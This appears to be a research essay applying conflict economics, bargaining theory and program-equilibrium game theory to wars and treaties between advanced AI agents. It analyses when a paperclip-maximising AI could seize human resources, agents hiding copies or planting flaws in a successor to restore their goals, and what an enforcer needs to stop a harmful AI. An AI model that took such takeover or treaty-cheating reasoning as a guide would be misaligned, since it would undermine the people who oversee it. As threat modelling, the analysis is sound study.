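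Most of what the agents need, such as power stations, chip factories and data centres, is also fixed in place, like the planets and Dyson spheres in the intergalactic case. A defender can still hide equipment underground or under the sea, keep many copies of its software, encrypt its plans and heavily defend its most important sites. These measures may be enough, but the defender lacks the enormous advantage that distance gives a scattered civilisation. The defender's advantage between galaxies is therefore no evidence that defenders would have the advantage on one planet.

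A partial improvement in defence might not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter it. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, because war is likely, and worst somewhere in between. If the same holds for artificial agents, a small shift towards defence could hurt both sides when attack starts with a large advantage.

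Sharing a planet also exposes both agents to attack from outside it. Wiblin says humanity is most vulnerable while it depends on a few predictable objects. However, he takes the Earth's survival for a billion years as evidence that no hostile galactic civilisation is nearby, and he thinks people could place backups on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years.

An agent could protect itself from a rival by moving factories and copies of itself into space. The move would take time, and the rival could probably watch the launches. If the rival expected the agent to be out of reach afterwards, it would have a reason to attack before the move was complete.

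## Whether unequal agents can coexist without an enforcer

Two neighbouring agents that can't quickly destroy each other must keep dividing their matter and free energy between weapons and whatever they want to produce. In some economic models of this choice, a rich agent and a poor one coexist indefinitely, while in others one agent ends up with everything. The result depends largely on how decisive an advantage in fighting is.

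### Contest functions

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most common contest function:

p = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and p is either the first side's chance of winning the whole prize or its share of a divisible prize. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal (F₁/F₂)ᵐ. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, meaning how steeply the odds rise with the ratio of efforts.

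| Decisiveness (m) | Result of a tenfold advantage | Advantage needed for 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 9,801 |
| 1 | 91% | 99 |
| 2 | 99% | 10 |

The required multiple is therefore about ten or about ten thousand, depending on m. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, noted that Lanchester's laws are the limiting case of infinite m, because under them the larger force, adjusted for effectiveness, always wins.

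In the same paper, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F₂ − F₁))),

where k plays a similar role to m. He expected Tullock's formula to suit open battlefields where both sides are fully informed, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors that tire or get distracted.

Under the difference formula, an agent that doesn't fight still keeps something, because finding and seizing all the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 on fighting and gets 93 per cent of the prize. The other side does best to spend nothing and accept the remaining 7 per cent.

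If the prize is worth 100 to both sides, neither has to arm. When both efforts are zero, one unit of fighting would raise a side's share by about one percentage point, which is worth no more than the unit of effort itself. Under Tullock's formula, however, somebody always arms, because even a tiny effort against an unarmed opponent raises a side's share from half to everything.

Under the difference formula, the ratio of resources is also a poor guide to who wins. With the same k, an agent with 100 units beats one with 50 in 88 per cent of fights, but an agent with 1,000 units loses to one with 500 only about twice in a billion fights. A defender with half its attacker's strength would therefore be much safer if both were small.

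### Why the poorer side may gain ground

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that the poorer side in a conflict often improves its position relative to the richer side, because it has more to gain from fighting and rationally puts a larger share of its resources into it.

Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a computer implementation named after Hirshleifer's paper, sets out the equations. Each side divides its resources R between production E and fighting F. Their combined income is

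I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s,

where A measures productivity and s measures how much each side's production depends on the other's. Tullock's formula then divides the whole income between them.

In the simplest case, A and s are both 1, so total income is the sum of the two productive efforts. Moving one unit from production to fighting lowers total income by one unit but raises that side's share of it. The first side does best when F₁ = m(1 − p)I, and the second when F₂ = mpI. Dividing these equations gives F₁/F₂ = (1 − p)/p, which equals (F₂/F₁)ᵐ. This requires F₁ = F₂. The two sides therefore fight equally hard and get equal incomes, however unequal their resources, provided that the poorer side has enough resources to fight that hard.

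Suppose m is 1 and the two sides have 200 and 100 units. Each puts 75 into fighting, which is 37.5 per cent of the richer side's resources and 75 per cent of the poorer's. They produce 150 units with the rest and get 75 each, so their incomes are equal, but both have less than if they had produced in peace and kept the results. With m = 1, incomes become equal whenever the richer side has at most three times the poorer's resources. The limit is five times if m is 0.5, and twice if m is 2.

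Beyond the limit, the poorer side puts everything it has into fighting and lives on what it wins. The table shows the results of the equations for agents with 1,000 and 100 units.

| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's fighting effort | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 177 | 470 | 353 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 232 | 537 | 232 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 235 | 648 | 117 | 5.5 |
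| 4 | 198 | 753 | 49 | 15.2 |

In the first three rows, the richer side's advantage falls below its initial ten to one, and the poorer side gets more than the 100 units it could have produced in peace. In the last row, the richer side's advantage grows. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. With a tenfold difference in resources, this starts to happen at an m of about 3.

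Greater dependence on each other's production doesn't necessarily make the agents more peaceful. If they have equal resources, each puts a fraction m/(1 + m) of them into fighting, whatever the value of s.

Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested the model on human subjects in 1998, and their results broadly supported it. It is less clear that the model applies to artificial agents, because it puts all income into a common pool that either side can raid and doesn't let the richer side use its extra resources to destroy the poorer one permanently. An agent with ten times its neighbour's resources might accept heavy losses in one war to end its neighbour's raids for good.

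The paradox also appears when the agents fight over something neither owns, such as an asteroid. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through this case with m = 1. Each side spends a quarter of the prize's value on fighting and has a half chance of winning, so each gains a quarter of the value on average. This is true even if one side is a million times richer, because each unit it spends beyond that quarter adds less than a unit to its expected winnings.

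The equality fails if the poorer side's resources are worth less than a quarter of the prize. For example, a side whose resources are worth 4 per cent of the prize spends them all and gains an average of 16 per cent of the prize, net of spending. Its richer rival spends 16 per cent and gains an average of 64 per cent.

According to the notes, the paradox arises partly because the model assumes that wealth has no effect on fighting skill. If the richer agent could buy better sensors and weapons, each unit of its effort would count for more. An agent whose effort is twice as effective per unit gains four ninths of the prize on average, while its rival gains one ninth. The model also assumes that what each side already owns is safe, so the richer agent can't begin by seizing the poorer one's factories.

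### When anarchy breaks down

In human wars, and probably in wars between machines, one side can use what it seizes this year to arm itself next year. Hirshleifer studied this kind of competition in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), where he defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regarded it as a spontaneous but fragile order that lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive.

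The first condition is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose one agent holds ten times as much territory as another, and each puts the same fraction of its territory's output into fighting. The fighting then redivides the territory according to Tullock's formula, and the process repeats.

| Decisiveness (m) | Ratio at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
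|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

Differences in territory shrink when m is below 1 and keep growing when it is above 1. Even below 1, the arrangement can be precarious. If one agent puts a larger fraction of its output into fighting than the other, the ratio of their territories settles at the ratio of those fractions raised to the power m/(1 − m). An agent that puts twice the fraction into fighting ends up with twice the territory if m is 0.5, but 512 times as much if m is 0.9.

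The second condition matters because fighting reduces production. In this version, if both agents choose their best long-run effort, each uses a fraction m/(2 − m) of its output for fighting, which is a third at m = 0.5 and 82 per cent at m = 0.9. Suppose the territory yields 100 units a year, which the agents divide equally, and each needs ten for repairs and power. After fighting, each has 33 units left at m = 0.5 but only nine at m = 0.9, which is too little to maintain itself. This resembles Omohundro's minimum size for any defence, except that here an agent of adequate size can fall below the minimum because it uses so much of its output for fighting.

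Hirshleifer expected that when anarchy breaks down, either a hierarchy or what he called "amorphy" replaces it. In amorphy, nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, reports that in such a model the mix of fighting and production breaks down when m exceeds a certain value greater than one, or when income needs go unmet. But if each side is a group whose members choose their own effort, Hausken found that the mix remains stable even at high m. Each member would rather leave the fighting to the others, so the group fights less fiercely. This could help a coalition of agents with different goals, but probably not an agent made of copies that share one goal and have no reason to shirk.

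Papazyan (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a model of human societies, in which lineages compete over many generations by accumulating power, which raises their chance of winning later conflicts over resources. In large societies with unchecked political competition, power and resources generically become concentrated in a few lineages. Unlike the poorer side in The Paradox of Power, which can start each contest afresh, a lineage in Papazyan's model inherits the results of earlier contests.

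### When the stronger simply takes

Some models leave out fighting. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein rank agents by power and let any agent seize a weaker one's goods without losing anything. The weaker agent can't resist, and agents can't form coalitions.

A weak agent in this jungle keeps only what no stronger agent wants. Suppose there are 100 units of a resource, the strongest agent can use 60, and each of two weaker agents can use 30. The strongest takes 60, the next takes 30, and the weakest gets the remaining 10. This arrangement is stable because the two stronger agents have as much as they can use. If the strongest could always use more, it would take all 100 units.

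The jungle combines perfect decisiveness with free conquest, which makes it harsher than Lanchester's equations, where a narrow winner loses most of its force.

James Jordan's *Pillage and Property* (2006) also assumes that conquest uses up no resources, but it allows coalitions. Any group can take what it likes from a less powerful group, and anyone who neither gains nor loses stays neutral. In the version Jordan called "wealth is power", a group's power is the total wealth of its members.

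Suppose three agents hold 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of everything. The largest can't rob both of the others at once, because together they are exactly as powerful as it is. It could rob one of them if the third stayed neutral, since 1/2 is more than 1/4. But it would then hold 3/4 and could take the remaining 1/4 from the third agent. A third agent that looks ahead therefore sides with the victim, and the attack fails. Offering the third agent part of the loot doesn't help, because the largest would still be stronger and could take everything back.

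The two smaller agents can't gain either, because together they only match the largest, and each is only as strong as the other. So the largest agent can hold twice as much as each of its neighbours without being able to safely take more.

An equal division is less stable. If each agent holds a third, any two can rob the other and end up with half each. They are then equally powerful, so neither can rob its partner. A division of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 also fails, because the largest agent can overpower the other two together. With 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second agent can rob the third to match the first, and the first has no reason to intervene.

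Jordan proved that in the stable arrangements every agent holds either nothing or a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8. One agent holding everything is also stable. With more agents, the inequality can be greater. Ten agents could hold 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, down to two with 1/512 each, so the largest share would be 256 times the smallest.

These arrangements show that inequality needn't lead to conquest even when attackers lose nothing by fighting, but they depend on exact ties. If the largest of the three agents grew from 50 to 51 per cent of the total wealth, it could take everything. Real agents would grow, suffer accidents and misjudge one another's strength, so they would need a margin of safety. The losses from fighting, which Jordan left out, could provide one.

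### An AI that declines to seek power

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) applies the jungle model to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI is more powerful than every human and always has a use for more resources, it takes everything.

However, the AI may have to spend resources to gain that power. In Gans's version, it starts with no power and faces humans ranked by strength. It keeps investing as long as the next increase in power brings in more than it uses up. Suppose the humans hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly over strengths from 0 to 1. If reaching strength s requires 25s² units, the AI gains by going all the way to strength 1, spending 25 units to take all 100. If it requires 100s² units, the AI stops at strength 0.5, having spent 25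 units to take 50, and the stronger humans keep theirs. The AI also has to fund each step with what it has already taken, so it must be able to take from the weakest humans at the start without spending anything.

Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the AI that created it and could take all its creator's resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. The paperclip AI faces the same control problem as humans who create a powerful AI. It can still safely create research specialists, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them.

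Gans concluded that the AI would remain unable to seize anything and would get its resources through voluntary trade, so its existence would leave humans no worse off. He noted that this conclusion depends on conditions that may not hold, and discussed two ways they could fail.

One objection is that the paperclip AI might give its specialist the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replied that the specialist could never be certain it had collected enough, so it would keep building up power, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted. But this reply assumes that a superintelligent AI would be no better than humans at specifying a goal, which Gans acknowledged he couldn't establish.

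The more serious problem arises if the AI can become more capable without creating a separate agent and can commit itself to its original goal. It then has no rival to fear, and a takeover is possible again. Omohundro's agents fit this description because they redesign themselves and try to preserve their goals. Gans said that his paper couldn't settle whether real AIs could do this.

The argument also depends on conflict being extremely decisive. In the jungle, a creator weaker than its specialist loses everything. Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 units and its specialist could seize 1,000. If the creator could defend even 2 per cent of that total, it would have 20 units and be better off switching the specialist on. The low decisiveness that protects weak agents in Hirshleifer's models would therefore weaken the AI's reason to leave the specialist off.

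The model includes only one AI, and it begins without power. If there were several, an AI that feared conquest by a rival might accept the risk of losing control of a specialist. Someone could also deliberately build a power-seeking AI, and the others' restraint would make them easier to rob.

### What would make an advantage decisive

No one has measured m for conflicts between advanced artificial agents, but it can be calculated for some idealised fights. If an advantage of R gives odds of W to one, m is log W / log R. Three machines that exchange random aimed fire with one equally good machine win 23 fights out of 24, so m is 2.9. In the Colonel Blotto game, a defender facing ten times its force on 1,000 sites keeps 5 per cent of them, so the attacker's odds are 19 to one and m is 1.3. If the attacker has only twice the defender's force, m is 1.6, so a single exponent is only an approximation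 even for one kind of fight.

Aimed fire makes m high, so the stronger side benefits when its targets are close, bright with waste heat or fixed in place. A single part that the defender can't do without also raises m, and so does a software flaw shared by every copy of an agent, if the attacker finds it first.

Concealment and distance lower m by making the attacker spend its extra resources on searching or covering empty space. Heat can also lower m. In the earlier example of two compact agents, ten times the mass and fuel gave only 4.6 times the sustained heat output. If that output determines fighting effort and m is 1, the larger agent gets 82 per cent instead of 91, unless it can split up.

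How fast an early lead grows also depends on how much of a defeated agent's matter and energy the victor can use. If the defender burns its stores, or encrypts whatever part of them a key can protect, the victor has less to use in the next war. This slows the runaway growth in the territory model even if each battle is just as decisive.

Some defences that lower m also lower income, which threatens Hirshleifer's other condition. An agent that works slowly to hide its waste heat may be almost impossible to find but produce too little to repair itself.

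## Why rational agents settle, and when settlement fails

A war between two agents destroys some of what they are fighting over, so both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division the war would produce and keep what it would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states ever fail to reach such an agreement. His model treats each state as a single rational agent, so it applies at least as well to artificial agents.

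### The range of possible settlements

Suppose an attacker and a defender both want an asteroid, whose value we set to 1. If they fight, the attacker wins all of it with probability p, which might come from a contest function; otherwise the defender keeps it. Fighting uses up resources worth c₁ to the attacker and c₂ to the defender, so the attacker expects p − c₁ from a war and the defender expects 1 − p − c₂.

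If they settle instead, the attacker gets a share x and the defender gets 1 − x. The attacker prefers this to war if x is greater than p − c₁. The defender prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c₂, or equivalently if x is less than p + c₂. Both therefore prefer settlement whenever x is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is c₁ + c₂ wide, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

In Fearon's example, two sides bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the full $100. Each expects a net $30 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each side at least $31 to a fight.

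An attacker that wins 95 per cent of the time leaves much less to bargain over. The table shows how a longer defence changes the bargaining range.

| Expected war | p | c₁ | c₂ | Attacker's share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 90–97% |
| Long and costly to both | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 65–100% |
| Long and costly mainly to the attacker | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 65–98% |
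| Long, with a greater chance that the attacker fails | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 40–73% |

If the defender can hold out for longer, the attacker will settle for less. But if a longer fight also hurts the defender, the defender will be willing to give up more to avoid it. In the second row, the defender would rather hand over the whole asteroid than fight.

How the agents bargain determines where in the range they settle. In one of Fearon's models, the attacker takes a share and the defender either accepts this or goes to war. The attacker then takes p + c₂, so the defender gains nothing from raising the attacker's costs. It can keep more only by lowering p or its own costs.

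Delay can help the defender even if defeat is certain. Suppose the defender keeps using the asteroid during the war, and the attacker values each year's income 1 per cent less than the previous year's. Winning the asteroid after 100 years is then worth only 37 per cent as much to the attacker as winning it today. An attacker that doesn't discount the future would care about the delay only because a longer war uses more resources.

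### Hidden strength

Fearon concluded that two rational agents can disagree about p, the attacker's chance of winning, only if one knows something the other doesn't. Suppose a defender has hidden half its factories. The attacker counts the factories it can see and puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, while the defender puts it at 40 per cent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting, the attacker demands at least 80 per cent of the prize and the defender won't give up more than 50 per cent.

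The defender could show the attacker its other factories, but the attacker would then know where to aim. This is a serious problem for weak agents that rely on concealment, because proving their strength would destroy it. Fearon found a similar problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't reveal its plan without making victory less likely.

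Agents can also agree about p and still fight because one doesn't know the other's costs. Suppose an attacker would win a war 70 per cent of the time and war would cost it 10 per cent of the prize, so it expects 60 per cent of the prize from fighting. The defender's costs are equally likely to be 5 or 25 per cent. The attacker can demand 75 per cent, which either kind of defender would accept, or 95 per cent, which only the high-cost kind would accept. The larger demand yields 77.5 per cent on average, so a rational attacker makes it and fights half the time.

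The defender gains nothing by announcing that its costs are low, because a high-cost defender would say the same. To be believed, it has to do something a high-cost defender would be unwilling to do. Fearon pointed out that such actions, like mobilising forces, often create a real risk of war.

Hidden information explains the start of a war better than its continuation. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) noted that fighters usually understand each other's strength after a few years, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. The long wars in Omohundro's intermediate regime would probably also need an explanation other than hidden information.

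### Promises that a stronger agent would break

Agents that know everything about each other may still fight if nobody can hold them to an agreement. Suppose one agent is building factories that will soon raise its chance of winning a war from 10 to 60 per cent, and a war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of what the two agents own. By attacking now, its neighbour can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of their present combined income in every future year. If the neighbour waits, the rising agent can later demand 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, leaving the neighbour with at most 52 per cent.

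The rising agent would promise to take less, because it expects only 8 per cent from a war now. But it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong, so its neighbour attacks. Fearon stressed that the neighbour fears the peace it would later have to accept, and may have no fear of being attacked.

Powell gives the general condition. If the rising agent's chance of winning increases from p to p + Δ, and war destroys a fraction d, a very patient neighbour attacks when

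(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

This simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d. When war destroys 20 per cent, any sudden increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. When war destroys at least half, no increase is enough, because Δ can't be greater than one. An agent that can make its own conquest ruinous can therefore grow without giving its neighbours this reason to attack.

A slow rise is less dangerous because the rising agent has time to compensate its neighbour in advance. If both agents value each year's income 1 per cent less than the previous year's, then by the same arithmetic the agent in the example can buy peace if its rise is steady and takes at least 54 years, though it would have to give its neighbour nearly everything at first. With a discount of 0.1 per cent a year, the rise would have to take about 540 years, so more patient agents would find this kind of war harder to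 avoid. Factories that double in number every few hours would shift the balance far too quickly for such payments to keep the peace.

An advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of the wars it starts but only 40 per cent of those its rival starts, and each side's costs are 15 per cent. The agent expects 75 per cent from a surprise attack, and its rival expects 45 per cent from attacking first. No division can give both at least that much. Fearon's general condition is that this happens when an agent's chances of winning if it strikes first and if it strikes second differ by more than the two sides' combined costs, c₁ + c₂. Tit-for-tat doesn't help, because the victim of the first attack may not survive to retaliate.

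Some concessions also shift power. If an agent gives up its only cooling plant, it can't resist the next demand. Fearon showed that a series of concessions needn't lead to war as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a danger when a concession makes the balance jump. The size of jump needed to cause war depends on who makes the offers. Powell found that any jump can be enough if the side demanding change makes them.

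Keeping the peace can use up more resources than a war would destroy. Suppose two equal agents each spend 15 per cent of their combined resources on defence every year, and a war would destroy 20 per cent. Peace leaves each with 35 per cent to use as it likes. War gives each an even chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, with nobody left to guard against. That averages 40 per cent, so both prefer war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. Omohundro expected such waste to motivate peace, but it could instead lead to war if the agents can't agree to disarm.

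### Prizes that can't be divided

Two agents might want a machine that is useless in pieces, such as a particle accelerator. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could cause war in principle, but doubted that they often do, because the two sides can take turns or one can pay the other.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is another commitment problem. Suppose one agent would win a war over an indivisible machine 70 per cent of the time, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the machine's value. Fighting is then worth 56 per cent of that value to the agent and 24 per cent to its rival. A lottery with the same odds is worth 70 and 30 per cent, so both prefer it. But whoever loses the draw has nothing, and can still expect 56 or 24 per cent from fighting. The lottery works only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

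### What agents could learn by inspecting each other

Advanced agents might be much better than states at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considers how far this would prevent war between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay belongs to Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

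Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make all agents reveal it. The strongest do so first, because a rival would otherwise assume they were only average. The rival then lowers its estimate of the agents that haven't revealed their strength, so the strongest of those reveal theirs too, and so on down to the weakest. This fails if the proof exposes a vulnerability, as it would for the defender with hidden factories.

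Clifton's remedy is for the agents to copy themselves and let the copies inspect one another. The copies report back only what the agents need for a settlement. In the factory example, they could report that the attacker's true chance of winning is 40 per cent without revealing where the factories are. An agent could also disclose its secrets on condition that the other commits to a particular agreement and promises not to exploit them. Clifton reports a 2022 result by DiGiovanni and Clifton that agents who can make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have at least one equilibrium that avoids wasteful conflict.

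Binding commitments would also avert preventive war. The rising agent could bind itself to stop growing, or to compensate its neighbour later. Two agents could even build a successor whose only goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement Clifton calls a "value handshake".

Early AGIs might be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even those that could make themselves more transparent might fall dangerously behind a rival while doing so. Later, a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that the only way to discover it would be to run a simulation that needs a lot of computation.

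Incompatible commitments can lead to war however well agents can disclose information and commit. In Fearon's example, two agents divide $100, and war is worth $30 to each. Suppose each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to commit to accepting no less than $60. Two flexible agents split the money equally, and a flexible agent facing a committed one accepts $40. If an agent thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be flexible, committing is worth $54 on average and staying flexible $48. If both agents reason this way, they both commit and fight. Even if each correctly estimates how likely the other is to commit, there is an equilibrium in which each commits half the time and a quarter of encounters end in war.

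Clifton suggests that agents whose demands conflict fall back on another round of bargaining before they fight. Partial improvements could make matters worse, since an agent whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

### Peace between programs

Omohundro's proposal for binding agreements, which he called "rational peace", relies on agents revealing their source code with proofs of how it will behave. His 2010 slides also propose surveillance that provably detects only specified things, safe shared infrastructure, and a constitution guaranteeing rights.

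The formal basis is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz studied program equilibria, which are pairs of programs where neither player gains by switching alone. One simple program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get three points each, while a player that switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most one.

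CliqueBot is brittle because two versions that behave identically but differ by a single character would defect against each other. Running the other program to see what it does isn't a general solution either, because the two programs may simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. The paper's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

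Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

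Real programs have to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of a FairBot with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that checking programs by proof can be made more efficient than mutual simulation. Omohundro suggested making it even more efficient by having each side supply the proof, so that the other only has to check it.

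FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues considered this a waste and designed PrudentBot, which defects against such a program. Before cooperating, PrudentBot requires a further proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A weak agent therefore can't secure peace with PrudentBot by promising never to retaliate.

Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. Transparency also doesn't make the terms fair. Clifton cites a 2010 theorem that conditional commitments and shared randomness can support any efficient outcome that gives each side more than it can guarantee itself. Binding programs could therefore enforce any division in Fearon's range, which still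 depends on who would win a war.

### Checking the hardware

In a program game, the program that a player submits is the one that acts, but a physical agent could show its rival one program and run another. Omohundro discussed a trick by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it added a secret entrance to Unix and inserted the same trick into new copies of itself. Someone could prove that all the source code was correct and still miss the entrance.

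Omohundro therefore wanted proofs at every level of a system, starting from proof checkers short enough for people to verify directly. He thought that machines with every atom in a specified place might be easier to verify than today's hardware, because they behave more like programs. But somebody still has to confirm that the atoms are in those places, and X-raying every atom would destroy the machine.

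The agents could scan a random sample of parts instead. If one part in a hundred is faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no faulty parts, but if only one in a million is faulty, it will almost certainly contain none. Building the shared machines together, with both sides watching each step, might be more reliable.

A complete inspection of one machine also cannot show whether its owner has hidden others, so an agent that survives by hiding will find it difficult to prove that it has nothing left hidden. If it bound nine tenths of itself to a treaty and left the rest in a distant orbit, its rival would have to search the surrounding space to find out.

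### Agents that want to do harm

Fearon's range assumes that each side regards war as a cost. Omohundro listed seven kinds of harmful system, and some of them might not:

- Sloppy systems, whose designers meant them to be safe but made mistakes.
- Simplistic systems, which do harm that nobody intended.
- Greedy systems, which want to control as much matter and free energy as possible.
- Destructive systems, which want to use up free energy as fast as possible.
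- Murderous systems, which want to destroy other systems.
- Sadistic systems, which gain when others fail to achieve their goals.
- Sadoprolific systems, which create as many others as possible in order to thwart them.

A greedy agent can bargain like any other, because war destroys things it wants. Spite makes bargaining harder. Suppose the attacker counts each unit the defender loses as worth s units to itself. Adding this to the attacker's payoffs in the earlier derivation shrinks the bargaining range from c₁ + c₂ to (c₁ + c₂)/(1 + s). The range is half as wide when s is one, and disappears only if the attacker cares about nothing except harming the defender. If both sides are equally spiteful, the width is (c₁ + c₂)(1 − s)/(1 + s), so the range disappears when s reaches one.

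Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but warns that training could produce milder forms. If developers select AIs for outperforming their rivals, an AI can benefit from harming a rival even when this lowers its own score.

Omohundro reports a proposal from Nick Bostrom for bargaining with a destructive agent that is unsure whether it will survive. The two sides build a new agent to replace them both. The new agent's utility function rewards destruction everywhere except in a protected zone, where the new agent pursues the other side's goals. The destructive agent gets a better chance of causing some destruction, and the other side's goals survive inside the zone.

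Whether both sides gain from a settlement depends on how the destructive agent values destruction. Suppose there are 100 units of free energy, a war would burn 20, and the destructive agent would win 40 per cent of the time and then burn the remaining 80. It expects war to burn 20 + 0.4 × 80, or 52 units, leaving its rival an average of 48. A settlement that gave the rival a zone of 48 units would leave the destructive agent 52 to burn, the same as it expects from war. If it cares only about the total burned, no zone is better than war for both sides.

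The deal becomes attractive if the destructive agent prefers guaranteed destruction to a gamble, or wants the destruction sooner. If the war would last a century and the agent discounts later destruction by 1 per cent a year, burning the 52 units is worth only as much to it as burning about 24 today. It would then accept a zone of up to about 76 units. A defender that can hold out for a long time therefore has a stronger bargaining position, even against an enemy that doesn't want its resources.

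Omohundro acknowledged that the handover would be very dangerous for both agents. If one shuts down its weapons before the successor is working, the other can destroy it and abandon the deal. Either could keep a hidden copy of itself, or plant a flaw in the successor that later restores its own goals. Omohundro suggested using formal proofs to check the system that carries out the agreement, but the proofs would face the same hardware problems as any other treaty.

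Transferring resources to the successor in small steps would limit what either side could gain by cheating at any one step. At some point, however, the successor would become stronger than either of its creators. If that happened suddenly, an agent that suspected its rival of secretly controlling the successor would have a reason to attack just beforehand.

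## What resource advantage an enforcer needs

Bargaining fails if one side breaks its promises or wants nothing the other can offer, and someone may then have to stop the harmful agent by force. Omohundro wanted to know how many times the agent's resources people would need to be highly confident of stopping it. He also expected negotiations to be much more likely to succeed if the enforcers of the social contract could win a war.

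In a war to enforce a contract, the enforcer attacks and the violator, the agent that broke the contract, defends. Whatever helps a weak agent survive a stronger neighbour therefore also helps a violator survive the enforcer.

### The handicap of being safe

Omohundro expected safe systems to start at a disadvantage. Harmful systems ignore the limits that make a system safe, so they can be more aggressive and use their resources more efficiently. A safe system needs more resources just to match them at computing and acting.

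The limits Omohundro proposed for early safe systems show why. Such a system would run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, restrict its own improvement, and shut down if its surroundings went outside tight bounds. An opponent could trigger the shutdown by pushing conditions past those bounds. Checking for errors also takes resources. Omohundro's example is the Univac I, an early computer that did every calculation on two arithmetic units to compare the results.

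Nobody has measured how much safety handicaps an enforcer. Suppose it halves the damage that each of the enforcer's units does, and the two sides are otherwise alike. To break even, the enforcer then needs 1.41 times the violator's resources under Lanchester's square law and twice the violator's resources under his linear law. If safety also halves the time each unit survives, the enforcer needs twice the violator's resources under the square law and four times under the linear law. Omohundro thought that a simple change to the utility function would turn a powerful safe design into a harmful one, so the two sides could easily be alike in other ways.

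Some safety rules delay the enforcer. If an enforcer must spend an hour proving that an action is safe, a violator that doubles its mass every hour will be twice as large when the action begins, and one that doubles every ten minutes will be 64 times as large.

### The required multiple in different models

The table lists the required multiples from the models discussed earlier. The third column gives the multiple when both sides' units are equally effective, and the fourth when the enforcer's units are half as effective.

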